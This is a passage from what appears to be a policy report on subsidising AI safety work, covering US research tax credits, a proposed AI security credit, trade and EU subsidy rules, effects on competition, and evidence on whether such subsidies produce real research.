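|---|---|---|
| Inventing a way to detect deception in models | Probably qualifies | Probably qualifies |
| Designing a test for an ability nobody has measured | Qualifies if it helps develop a product | Qualifies if the technical problem is hard enough |
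| Retraining a filter after a new jailbreak | Only if engineers have to experiment | Only if engineers face real technical uncertainty |
| Repeating standard tests before each release | No | No |
| Running classifiers on customer traffic | No | No |
| Reading conversations that a monitor has flagged | No | No |
| Studying how governments should oversee AI | No | No |

In the United States, section 41 generally excludes software that a company develops mainly for its own use, but makes an exception for software used in qualifying research (IRS, 2016). A monitoring tool used to examine models during experiments could qualify for this exception, while one that only helps staff sort abuse reports may have to pass a stricter test of innovation and financial risk.

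The credit is more generous for staff with mixed duties. If at least 80 percent of an employee's work qualifies, the company can count the whole salary. A researcher could therefore spend one day a week on routine tests without reducing the claim. However, companies can count only 65 percent of what they pay outside researchers, but 100 percent of computer rental, according to the tax consultancy Swanson Reed. This makes hiring an independent laboratory slightly less attractive than doing the same research in-house.

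The American credit also excludes the part of any research that someone else, including a government, funds, as Treasury noted in its 1989 rules. If a federal agency paid half the cost of a safety project, the developer could claim the credit only on the other half. This prevents some of the double payment that British rules allow.

Cowx reports that many companies struggle to prove that their costs qualify. In March 2026, manufacturing associations asked Treasury to reform the audits and compliance rules for the credit, arguing that these reduce its value.

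### Reserved and owned compute

Under Treasury's 1989 regulations, a developer can claim the American credit for rented compute only if somebody else owns and operates the computer, it is off the developer's premises, and the developer is not its "primary user". Treasury has never revised these conditions or proposed new ones, according to The Tax Adviser.

The last condition is a problem for frontier developers because they often reserve large numbers of chips for themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI asked Treasury to modernise the rule. For a developer whose research spending is already above its benchmark, another $100 million of reserved compute would earn about $11 million in credits that year if it qualifies, and nothing otherwise.

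Andrew Leahey, who teaches tax law at Drexel University, supports OpenAI's request in *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). He argues that the rule was meant to stop companies from renting their own computers back to themselves, whereas developers reserve capacity for security and performance. He suggests presuming that a customer is buying a service if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment on its own premises and bears the burdens of ownership. Tax officials could still reject the claim if the customer bore the risk of the equipment losing value.

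Leahey's test is better than counting users, but it would leave the treatment of some of the largest contracts unclear. A developer that commits to paying for chips over most of their useful life bears much of the risk that they lose value, even if a cloud provider owns them.

A separate dispute concerns chips that companies own. *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Meta treats its AI data centres as "pilot models" and claims the credit on their chips as research supplies. Equipment that a company depreciates over several years does not normally count as supplies, so the claim relies on the "pilot model" label.

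Meta's research credits rose from $700 million in 2023 to $3.9 billion in 2025, Dina reports. TechRadar's *Meta told the IRS its AI data centers are experimental* puts the credit's estimated cost to the government in 2025 at $32.1 billion, of which Meta's share is about 12 percent. The public figures do not show how much of Meta's credit came from data centres. Meta says it uses incentives Congress created for companies that invest in research, but it warns investors in its filings that the tax authorities could reject some of its claims.

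Seven Democratic senators asked Meta in October 2026 how much of the credit came from chips and other data-centre equipment (Gioino, 2026, *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*). House Democrats had already asked Treasury to exclude ordinary data-centre costs (Common Dreams, *Meta Under Fire for Exploiting Tax Credit to Save Billions*).

Mayer Brown reports that Senator Ron Wyden, the next chairman of the committee responsible for tax, has drafted a bill that would limit data centres' access to the credit. If the limit also covered rented compute, it could make safety research more expensive, since safety and capability researchers use the same chips. The cost of a tax credit can also grow quickly when companies claim it before officials check their claims, as the rise in Meta's claims shows.

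### A 25 percent credit for safety

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes an AI-specific tax credit worth 25 percent of a developer's qualifying spending on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. Tax officials could consult technical agencies on the definitions, and the credit would end after ten years. The group lobbied Republicans to include it in their 2025 tax package, Axios reported, but the final law did not contain it.

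The proposal covers research in eight areas, including alignment, protection against attacks, fairness, data privacy, and how people work with AI. Some of this research would help developers sell products, and ordinary cybersecurity projects might also qualify. Governance research could qualify, although the existing credit excludes social science. The proposal does not cover routine monitoring, so developers would still pay most of their running costs.

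The publication rule would let outsiders judge whether the research was useful, while letting companies redact dangerous details. The policy requirement would change less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had suitable policies, according to *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's explanation of the proposal on the group's website. California has since made such policies compulsory for the largest frontier developers.

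Haykel illustrates the credit with an invented developer, Matrix, which has a pre-tax income of $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He calls 25 percent of that spending, or $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of its income. But exempting $10 million from a 21 percent tax saves Matrix only $2.1 million, or 5.25 percent of its research spending. A true 25 percent credit would cut its tax bill by $10 million.

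The memo requires spending to exceed the previous year's, but it also leaves unclear whether the credit then applies to all the spending or only to the increase. The table shows the difference this makes if Matrix spent $32 million the year before.

| Design | Tax saved | Share of the $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent credit on all spending | $10 million | 25% |
| Tax exemption for 25 percent of all spending | $2.1 million | 5.25% |
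| 25 percent credit on the $8 million increase | $2 million | 5% |
| Tax exemption for 25 percent of the increase | $0.42 million | 1.05% |

If the credit covers all spending, one extra dollar can determine whether the company gets anything. If Matrix spent $40 million last year and spends exactly $40 million again, it gets nothing, but one more dollar earns it $10 million. By adding a dollar every year for ten years, it could collect about $100 million for spending a total of $55 more on research. The rule would at least discourage cuts. A developer that cut its spending from $41 million to $36 million would save $5 million but lose more than $10 million in credits.

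### Why last year's spending makes a poor baseline

Crediting only the increase avoids paying $100 million for almost nothing, and it seems to fit Haykel's aim of supporting new research instead of existing work. But it leaves developers with very little incentive to do more. If *x*ₜ is a company's spending in year *t*, the credit is

0.25 × (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁)

An extra dollar this year earns 25 cents now. It also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which costs the company 25 cents of credit then. At a 5 percent discount rate, the extra dollar is worth

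0.25 − 0.25/1.05 ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2 cents. The incentive is therefore 1.2 percent, not 25 percent. If the "credit" were really a tax exemption, as in the Matrix example, it would be about a quarter of a cent per dollar.

The government could still pay a lot. A developer that doubles its safety spending every year would receive 12.5 percent of that spending, even if the spending would have grown just as fast without the credit.

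Companies could get round the baseline by varying their spending. A developer that spent $60 million and $20 million in alternate years, instead of a steady $40 million, would have the same average spending but receive a $10 million credit every other year, because it would not have to pay anything back when its spending fell. It could do this by changing when it pays for large blocks of compute. The ten-year end date would also give companies a reason to delay research until the final year, when an extra dollar earns the full 25 cents because there is no credit the following year for it to reduce.

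The existing research credit has a milder version of this problem. An extra dollar of research spending earns about 11.1 cents at first, then reduces the credit by about 1.8 cents in each of the next three years. At the same discount rate, the incentive is about 6 percent, five times as high. The original research credit of 1981 used the full average of the previous three years as its baseline, and Congress replaced that method in 1989. A safety credit with a baseline fixed before the scheme began would give the full 25 percent on each extra dollar above it, but that baseline would soon be too low for a fast-growing company.

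### A credit modelled on rare-disease drugs

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel use the tax credit for rare-disease drugs as their model. It currently covers 25 percent of qualifying clinical testing costs, regardless of past spending. On the same terms, Matrix would receive $10 million for its $40 million of research and another 25 cents for each extra dollar it spent. The incentive would be about 20 times as strong as under a credit for the yearly increase in spending. But if Matrix would have spent $32 million anyway, $8 million of the $10 million would pay for research it already planned.

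According to Narotzki, the two proposed in their earlier draft to cover alignment research, testing against attacks, research into how models reach their decisions, and staff training in secure design. They would start with broad categories that officials can verify and refine them later. Starting broad is sensible if the alternative is waiting for perfect measures of safety, but broader categories let companies claim for more of their existing work, and this credit would have no baseline to limit the cost.

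The drug credit also relies on a regulator, rather than tax officials, to decide which drugs treat rare diseases. The United States has no equivalent regulator to certify AI safety research. Clinical trials end when a drug is approved or abandoned, while safety tests continue with every new model, so an AI credit could be much harder to wind down.

Their second tax break would go to customers who buy AI products that meet safety standards. Since customers pay for as long as they use a model, this could help developers pay for routine monitoring, which research credits do not cover. But the cost would depend on sales, not on safety spending. A 3 percent credit on all of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost about $509 million, slightly more than the $493 million assumed earlier for its safety compute. Customers might also keep some of the benefit through lower net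 prices, leaving the developer with less than it needs for the extra work.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers. Unlike ordinary clawback, this would penalise a bad result, which would give companies a reason to make the research effective. It could also discourage them from reporting serious incidents, unless the penalty for hiding one were larger than the lost credit.

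### World trade rules

Subsidies that are lawful at home can still cause disputes abroad. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, in force since 1995, bans subsidies that depend on exports or on the use of domestic goods. Member governments can also challenge other subsidies that favour particular companies or industries and harm their countries' trade.

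The agreement originally protected certain subsidies from challenge. The nearest parallel to a subsidy for a new AI safety duty was the exemption for helping companies adapt existing facilities to new environmental laws. A government could make a single payment of up to 20 percent of the cost of adapting, but could not pay to operate the new equipment. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer that spent $10 million installing a legally required monitoring system and $5 million a year running it could have received a single payment of up to $2 million.

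Another exemption, more generous to research, let governments pay up to 75 percent of the cost of industrial research and 50 percent of the cost of early development, including running costs that arose directly from the work. The negotiators therefore distinguished between research and daily operation much as EU law does now.

These exemptions lapsed at the end of 1999 because the members did not agree to extend them. Governments may still give such subsidies, but other members can challenge them. Under a stricter rule that lapsed at the same time, subsidies covering a company's operating losses were presumed to cause serious harm unless they were one-off payments that gave the company time to find a lasting solution.

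Even if the exemptions returned, they would have little effect on AI services. The agreement covers trade in goods, and its best-known remedy is an extra import duty that cancels out the subsidy. A customer in Brazil who pays for access to a model in California receives no shipment that customs officers can tax. The agreement might apply if a company built a subsidised model into a car or a robot, but the complaining country would have to show how much of the safety subsidy had benefited that product.

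A separate WTO agreement covers services. In it, members recognised that subsidies can distort trade and promised to negotiate rules, but they have never agreed on any. A government that believes a foreign subsidy has harmed its companies can ask for consultations. Its case may be stronger if the other country promised to treat foreign computer-service companies equally and then subsidised only domestic ones, although countries can list exceptions to such promises.

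Britain has accepted stricter commitments in its trade agreement with the EU. The agreement covers subsidies for services as well as goods, and most of the principles in the British Act come from it. If a British subsidy seriously harmed trade or investment with the EU, the EU could respond with trade measures. The United States has no comparable agreement with Britain or the EU.

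## Would support distort competition between AI developers?

A safety subsidy could help some AI developers at the expense of others, especially if only one company can get it or if it pays for work that companies already do. A grant that covers only extra safety work gives its recipient much less of an advantage, because the company must spend the money on something its customers may not notice. There is no such scheme to study, so the evidence comes from economic models and from the reaction to other requests for public money.

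### Freed money and freed chips

In the earlier example of a €50 million safety bill, a government that paid half the whole bill would give the developer €17.5 million for work it had to do or already planned. Whether the developer would put that money into capability research depends on how easily it can raise money elsewhere. A company that investors are keen to fund has probably already paid for every research project it expects to be profitable, so the extra cash would mostly benefit its shareholders. A company short of cash might train a larger model or cut its prices. The sum would be tiny compared with Anthropic's quarterly compute bill of nearly $10 billion, but it could determine whether a start-up keeps up with its rivals.

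Free chip time has a stronger effect on rich companies than cash does, because when chips are scarce even a rich company can't quickly buy more. If a developer moves its existing evaluations to a public computer, it frees up its own chips for capability research. This doesn't happen if the public computer runs only tests that the developer would not otherwise have done. A funder could therefore require the developer to keep devoting at least the same share of its own compute to safety.

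### Grant offices and weak companies

Applying for a grant and accounting for it costs roughly the same whatever the grant's size. If the application, time records and audit cost €150,000, they use up 2 percent of a €7.5 million grant but 75 percent of a €200,000 one. Small developers may therefore not apply, while large ones can hire staff just to handle grants. Short forms and fixed payments for small claims would reduce the large developers' advantage.

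A subsidy can also keep a badly run company in business, where it uses chips and staff that a better competitor could have used. This happens only if the subsidy is large compared with the company's losses. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue, so a refund of its safety costs would probably not have decided whether it survived. The risk is greater with a small developer that spends much of its budget on safety. An end date for the subsidy would limit this risk, and so would the EU's rule excluding companies in financial difficulty. But when only a few developers remain, keeping a weak one in business may be better for customers than losing it.

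### Higher prices for chips

Some of the subsidy can end up with cloud providers and chipmakers. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed for a year, safety work accounts for 5 percent of spending on them, and every buyer has a fixed budget. If the government matches what companies spend on chips for safety, that spending doubles and total spending rises by 5 percent. With no extra chips to buy, the price of a chip-hour also rises by 5 percent, and suppliers collect the whole subsidy.

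Safety work still benefits, because its share of the chips rises from 5 to about 9.5 percent. Everyone else, including developers that received no subsidy, gets nearly 5 percent fewer chips. If suppliers can add capacity quickly, prices rise less and more of the benefit stays with the companies that receive the aid. A small scheme would hardly affect prices. Subsidies for salaries can likewise raise pay, since experienced safety researchers are scarce too.

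In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) warn that government contracts with dominant AI companies could make it harder for new competitors to emerge. Compute vouchers that only the largest cloud providers accept would carry the same risk.

### When a compute subsidy is worth its cost to consumers

Customers can benefit from a compute subsidy if the developer passes some of it on. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a market with one developer and two companies that adapt its AI model for their own customers, as makers of legal software do with OpenAI's models. The companies fine-tune the model, which means training it further on specialist data, and more data improves their products. The developer charges them for fine-tuning and for each use of the fine-tuned model.

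In the model, the government pays a share *x* of the developer's compute costs for fine-tuning. The developer then lowers its price for fine-tuning, the companies use more data, and their customers get better products. Consumer surplus, which is the value of a product to its buyers minus what they pay, therefore always rises. Qian and colleagues consider the subsidy cost-effective only if this gain is larger than the public spending:

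*CS*′ − *CS* > *x* *c*F (*V*₁′² + *V*₂′²)

Here *CS* and *CS*′ are consumer surplus without and with the subsidy, and *V*₁′ and *V*₂′ are the amounts of data the two companies use with it. A higher *c*F means that training on a given amount of data takes more compute, and a higher *c*V means that preparing the data costs more. The subsidy can pass the test only if *c*F + 2*c*V is below a threshold, because at higher costs the public money buys too little improvement. The paper's formal results and conclusion both support this condition, although parts of its policy discussion state the reverse.

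To illustrate the test with a simplified version, suppose the two companies do not compete for the same customers and the model's quality before fine-tuning is zero. If *C* stands for *c*F + 2*c*V, each company uses *V* = 1/(4*C* − 2) units of data and sells *CV* units of its product, and its customers gain (*CV*)²/2. The subsidy lowers *C* by *x* *c*F, and the threshold for *C* is 1. The table uses invented costs that put *C* on either side of this threshold, with *c*V at 0.3 and *c*F at either 0.2 or 0.6.

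| Subsidy rate | Consumer gain per €100 of subsidy, low costs (*C* = 0.8) | Consumer gain per €100 of subsidy, high costs (*C* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | €115 | €68 |
| 50 percent | €103 | €57 |
| 60 percent | €97 | €51 |

When costs are low, the net benefit is largest at a subsidy rate of about 33 percent and turns negative above about 55 percent. Qian and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. Higher rates help up to a point, but beyond it the companies do so much fine-tuning that the public cost grows faster than the benefit.

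The paper's main real example is Beijing, which budgets 100 million yuan a year for compute subsidies that cover up to 30 percent of a company's costs. Shenzhen budgets 500 million yuan and covers up to 50 percent. Both rates would pass the test under the lower cost assumption and fail it under the higher one. The paper does not estimate actual costs in either city, so it remains unclear whether the programmes are worth the money. Its analysis suggests that such subsidies are more likely to be worthwhile as compute gets cheaper.

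A subsidy always raises the developer's profit. In the low-cost example, a 30 percent subsidy raises it by €80 for every €100 of public money, but the test leaves out this gain because it covers only consumers. The companies that adapt the model can be worse off if compute is expensive, because they spend more on preparing data and may pay more each time their customers use the product.

Qian and colleagues model consumer benefit rather than safety, so a safer product would count only as far as customers valued it, and harm to other people would not count. Because their model has only one developer, they also cannot show whether a subsidy would help that developer beat a rival.

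### Who benefits from subsidised safety training

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a similar economic model that includes safety work, although it covers everyday failures such as bad advice and excludes catastrophes. Both the developer and the companies that use its AI can pay for extra safety training. The developer's training helps all of these companies at once, but the developer recovers only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may do too little. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy could correct this, partly funded by taxes on the developer and its business customers.

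However, a subsidy to the developer may only change who does the work. Suppose each company that builds products on the developer's model wants 100 units of safety training. The developer supplies 40, so each company adds 60. If a subsidy raises the developer's contribution to 70, each company cuts its own to 30 and the products are no safer. In Tsoy's model, safety improves only if the developer supplies more than 100 units or the government subsidises the companies instead. The companies also save money, which could give them an advantage over competitors that use another developer's model.

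### Fixed costs and small developers

Protecting competition can also be a reason to give aid. Some safety costs, such as setting up a system for reporting incidents, hardly depend on a company's size. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or raise development costs by up to 17 percent. A bill of €400,000 would take 20 percent of a €2 million annual budget, but 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one.

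Abiri disputes the common claim that compliance costs are fatal to start-ups. The law can also spare small companies many of these costs, as the AI Act does by placing its systemic-risk duties only on developers of the most capable models. But placing all duties on the specialist companies that adapt general models might burden small firms and slow the adoption of AI, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

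Pressure to be safe can help newcomers. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models a market in which established companies have to meet higher safety standards than new ones to protect their reputations. Because safety can reduce performance, this makes it easier for newcomers to compete. A subsidy for the established companies' safety work could remove this advantage. However, there is little reason to protect an advantage that comes from being less safe, and the paper examines only whether newcomers can enter the market, not whether they survive.

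### Choosing who can apply

An example shows how much the choice of recipients matters. Suppose every developer must spend €2 million a year on safety plus 1 percent of its revenue. A large developer with revenue of €10 billion pays €102 million, while a small one with revenue of €20 million pays €2.2 million. The table shows what remains of these costs after different kinds of aid.

| Aid | Public cost | Large developer's safety cost as a share of revenue | Small developer's safety cost as a share of revenue |
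|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 1.02% | 11% |
| Half the cost for both | €52.1 million | 0.51% | 5.5% |
| Half the cost for the small developer only | €1.1 million | 1.02% | 5.5% |
| Half the cost for the large developer only | €51 million | 0.51% | 11% |
| €1 million for each developer | €2 million | 1.01% | 6% |

If aid is open to all on the same percentage terms, the large developer gets 98 percent of the money, even though the terms look neutral. Limiting the aid to the small developer gives that company the same help for about a fiftieth of the cost, which is a much better use of public money if the aim is to preserve competition.

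A size limit would give a company just below it a reason not to grow, and a large developer might buy a small one for its subsidised safety work. The limit would also exclude the developers of the most capable models, whose safety failures could do the most damage. A fixed payment to every developer needs no size limit and costs little more, although people could set up companies mainly to collect it.

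Aid to one large developer harms competition most, because it widens the gap between that company and everyone else. A government might still choose one recipient if only that company could do the work, such as studying a fault in its own model. It could reduce the harm by paying only the extra cost of that work and requiring the company to share any methods and tools that are safe to publish.

### OpenAI's requests for federal support

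The reaction to OpenAI's requests for infrastructure support suggests that people would be suspicious of a large developer asking for safety money. In October 2025, the company asked the White House to work with Congress to extend a 35 percent tax credit for the chip industry to AI data centres, servers and electrical grid equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). The credit would be worth $3.5 billion for a $10 billion data centre if the whole cost qualified.

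The following month, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee some of the industry's financing, which would leave taxpayers to cover loans a company could not repay. Tangermann's *No Bailouts* reports that she quickly withdrew the idea and that chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed officials also ruled out a guarantee.

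Business Day's *OpenAI's Altman pushes US for wider Chips Act credit* (2025) reports that Altman kept asking for the tax credit. In *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*, Senator Elizabeth Warren told the company she was concerned that it was preparing the ground for government guarantees.

Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares such support with the land and loans that Washington gave railway companies in the 1860s. Some of those companies became local monopolies and charged farmers in small towns up to twice as much per unit of weight as customers on longer routes with competing lines. In 1887, decades after the subsidies began, Congress created a regulator to stop this. The article concludes that companies should have to offer publicly financed AI infrastructure to everyone on fair terms. Requiring subsidised developers to share their safety tools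 would apply the same principle.

The dispute is only indirect evidence about safety subsidies. OpenAI was asking for help with its commercial expansion, and the idea of a guarantee alarmed people because its potential cost was unknown. A capped grant for extra testing would not carry the risk of an open-ended cost, but its supporters would still have to explain why taxpayers should help such a valuable company.

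A government can also favour one developer without giving it a grant. In July 2026, Nvidia was discussing about $250 billion in guarantees for OpenAI's use of a planned data centre in Ohio, according to Mint's *A $250 billion AI boost*. The electricity would come from a US government-controlled project, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had a key role in deciding which companies could have it. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had also talked to him about the site. If chips and power are scarce, a decision like this could affect competition far more than a safety grant would.

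### Subsidy contests between countries

If developers can easily move their safety teams, governments that want to host them may try to outbid each other. Suppose two countries each offer €5 million to attract the same 50 researchers. Whichever country wins, the company collects €5 million and the world gets no extra safety research. Competing to fund new research would be less wasteful, because other countries can use the published results. Sitaraman and Parek describe nine governments that are building or planning their own AI infrastructure, partly for national security, so the pressure to compete already exists.

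The EU uses state aid law to limit subsidy contests among its members. Since July 2023, its Foreign Subsidies Regulation has also let the European Commission act against subsidies from governments outside the EU. The regulation could apply to an American or British developer that receives safety aid at home and sells its models in the EU.

According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Final Guidelines*, the regulation, like state aid law, covers support limited to particular companies or industries. It would therefore probably apply to an American tax credit for AI safety but not to a general research credit. The Commission can act only if a subsidy distorts competition in the EU, and a developer would not need the Commission's permission before accepting a grant from its own government.

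That test is not hard to meet. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Foreign Subsidies Regulation* explains that the Commission's January 2026 guidelines require only that the subsidy contribute to a distortion, and that potential harm is enough. The Commission then weighs the harm against any positive effects and asks whether a less distorting measure could have achieved them. A developer could argue that its subsidised tests also protect people in Europe. That argument would be more convincing if its accounts showed that the money had paid only for extra tests.

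If the harm outweighs the benefits, the Commission can make the company repay the subsidy, sell assets or give others access to its infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s New Guidelines on the EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*. Companies must notify the Commission of foreign support before certain mergers and public tenders. The Commission can also ask to be notified of smaller deals if it suspects a company received foreign subsidies in the previous three years, according to 1848's *Commission publishes Foreign Subsidies Regulation Guidelines*. A subsidised American developer that wanted to buy a French start-up or supply a chatbot to a European ministry might therefore have to explain its safety grants.

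The Commission has so far concentrated its enforcement on other industries. It has opened an in-depth investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and raided the headquarters of the online retailer Temu, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Guidelines on the Foreign Subsidies Regulation*. It does not appear to have opened a case about public support for an AI developer's safety work.

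## Would support lead to more safety work and safer AI?

A subsidy would almost certainly raise the safety spending that developers report. Studies of research subsidies in other industries suggest that some of the increase would pay for real work, some would be existing spending relabelled as safety work, and some would go to higher pay. No comparable evidence exists on whether the work would make AI safer, and in one economic model a badly aimed subsidy could increase the risk.

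Economists call the extra activity a subsidy causes its additionality, and often express it as extra spending per euro of public money. In the earlier example of a €50 million safety bill, a grant of €7.5 million for €15 million of extra work has a ratio of 2. If the government paid half the whole bill, the same extra work would cost it €25 million and the ratio would be 0.6.

### More research in Britain

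Some of the best evidence that research subsidies can produce real work comes from Britain. In August 2008 the government let larger companies claim the generous research tax relief meant for small and medium-sized ones, raising the limit on total assets from €43 million to €86 million. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it. The two groups were alike before the change, so a later difference was probably due to the relief.

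The study covered 5,888 companies with assets between €61 million and €111 million in 2007. Being below the asset limit raised research spending by about £60,400 a year on average, compared with an earlier average of £74,000. These averages are low because only 259 of the companies reported any research between 2006 and 2008. Some companies below the limit didn't qualify, for instance because they had too many employees, so the effect on those that did qualify was larger, and the relief more than doubled their research spending.

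Patent filings rose by about 60 percent. This is good evidence of real work, because the relief did not depend on patents, so companies had no reason to inflate the number. Filings also rose in the United States and at the European Patent Office, where they cost more than in Britain, so the extra patents were probably not trivial. Relabelling would have caused a matching fall in companies' other expenses, but the researchers found none.

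The study estimates that the whole British scheme produced about 2 pounds of private research for each pound of public money between 2006 and 2011. The effects lasted up to seven years, but the relief was available throughout that time, so the study can't show whether companies would have kept up the research without it.

The effect was statistically clear only in industries where companies hold little cash, which suggests they have trouble funding research themselves. The journal version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), also attributes the large effects to companies short of finance. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to how a small firm that tests AI models would respond to support, but a poor guide to how a developer as well funded as Anthropic would.

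The size of the effect is also uncertain because so few of the companies did research. In the 2020 version, the central estimate is a rise in research of about 4 percent for each 1 percent fall in its cost. The researchers could rule out a rise of less than 1.1 percent, and most earlier studies found a rise of 1 to 2 percent.

The relief also helped companies that did not receive it. In technology fields with fewer than about 200 companies, each extra pound spent on research raised patenting at a related company by about 40 percent as much as at the company that spent it. AI safety is also a small field, so published research might have a similar effect, but daily monitoring of one company's customers would not help other companies in this way.

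### Relabelled research in China

Chinese companies had a stronger reason to relabel other spending as research. From 2008, a company certified under the InnoCom programme paid 15 percent tax on its profits instead of 25 percent if its research spending reached a set share of sales. A company that fell just short got no reduction. The threshold was 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones.

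Using tax records, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that many companies reported research spending just above the threshold for their size. Among companies close enough to the threshold to respond, the programme raised reported research in 2011 by about 25 percent at large companies, 17 percent at medium-sized ones and 10 percent at small ones.

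Other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at the same thresholds. At large companies the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report. Chinese accounting rules count research as an administrative expense, so a company could easily relabel a manager's salary or a travel bill as research. Some of the drop may reflect better bookkeeping or a real shift of resources, but the researchers' main results hardly changed when they assumed that these explained a quarter of the drop.

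They then fitted a model of companies' choices to the data for large companies. Among those that joined the programme, relabelling accounted for an average of 24.2 percent of reported research. The share varied from 4.3 percent at some companies to 42.3 percent at others. Real research also increased by 16.4 percent at the median company.

The 24.2 percent is the relabelled share of all reported research, so relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase. Suppose a company did 100 million yuan of research before the programme and now does 116.4 million. If 24.2 percent of what it reports is relabelled, it reports 153.6 million. Only 16.4 million of the 53.6 million increase, or about 31 percent, is real. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it shows why a funder should not judge a scheme by the rise in reported spending.

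The way a government pays also affects relabelling. Chen and colleagues compared InnoCom with an American-style research credit by the tax revenue lost for a given increase in real research. InnoCom scored 2.5, where lower is better. The credit scored about 0.15 if nobody relabelled, but 4.13 if companies relabelled as much as they did under InnoCom. The two scored the same when companies under the credit relabelled about 14 percent.

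InnoCom companies had to apply in advance and pass a special audit. A tax credit open to everyone spreads auditors over many more companies, so each company is less likely to be caught relabelling costs. A grant scheme for a handful of frontier developers has an advantage over a general tax credit here, because officials could examine every recipient closely.

### Higher pay for the same researchers

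Even honest spending can buy less work than it appears to. Most research money goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists grows slowly, so employers with more money may just bid for the same people. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found from American survey data that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, with the largest rises in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

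Engineers in fields with little connection to defence, including mining and civil engineering, did not get these pay rises, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article about the finding. This makes it more likely that government money caused them. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work could be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, so the subsidy displaced some of their research.

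The effect depends on how many more researchers a pay rise attracts. If 1 percent more pay attracts *k* percent more researchers, the share of a small increase in the salary budget that goes on pay is

1 / (1 + *k*)

If *k* is 0.5, two-thirds of the extra money goes to higher pay. A 50 percent rise in the salary budget would then increase the number of staff by only about 14 percent.

The British comparison might not detect this problem, because companies on both sides of the limit hire from the same pool and would face the same pay rise. The extra patents show that the subsidised companies did more research, but some of their new researchers may have left other useful work.

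### Why both problems could be worse in AI

Nobody has measured relabelling or pay rises under an AI safety subsidy, so what follows is inference from these other cases. McAleese counts about 600 people worldwide in technical safety work. A scheme that tried to pay for another 100 would need to expand that workforce by a sixth, and most candidates would already have a good job.

Some of the new safety staff could come from organisations that check AI developers, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. These organisations hire people with similar skills and would have to match the higher pay or lose staff. The subsidy might then increase testing inside companies while reducing the independent testing that holds them accountable. Hiring from capability research would be more useful, because it would expand safety work and slow capability work. Over several years, higher pay should also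 draw more students into the field. A scheme that starts small and grows on a published timetable would therefore waste less on pay than one that spends heavily in its first year.

Relabelling is easier when nobody can define the subsidised activity precisely. An auditor in China could at least ask whether a travel bill was related to research. At an AI developer, the relabelled work might itself be research on a method that makes a model both safer and easier to sell. In the Chinese model, companies with fewer promising research projects relabelled more. A developer told to spend more on safety before it has worthwhile new projects would have the same incentive to relabel.

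Together, the two problems can considerably reduce a scheme's value. Suppose the developer in the €50 million example reports €15 million of extra work and receives €7.5 million, but a quarter of the reported work is relabelled. The real extra spending is €11.25 million, of which a third, €3.75 million, goes on staff. If the scheme also raises safety researchers' pay by 20 percent, that €3.75 million buys only as much work as €3.1 million did before. The government has paid €7.5 million for about €10.6 million of real work, so the additionality ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. The pay rise also increases the cost of the company's existing safety staff from €15 million to €18 million, which looks like more safety spending but pays for no extra work.

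### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

A subsidy can increase safety work without reducing risk, because it can also change how hard developers compete. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* models this with developers who buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Developers with better performance are more likely to win the race. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, but if somebody does, every developer is harmed.

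Let *P* be the compute a developer uses for performance and *S* the compute it uses for safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each. Then

performance = *B* × *P*^β

safety = *A* × *S*^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe, which is the safety tax in this model.

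Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both *S* and *P*. Its safety is then multiplied by

2^(α − θβ)

If α, β and θ are all 0.5, the odds improve from 19 to 22.6. If θ is 1.5 instead, they fall to 16, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute raises safety only if θ is less than α/β.

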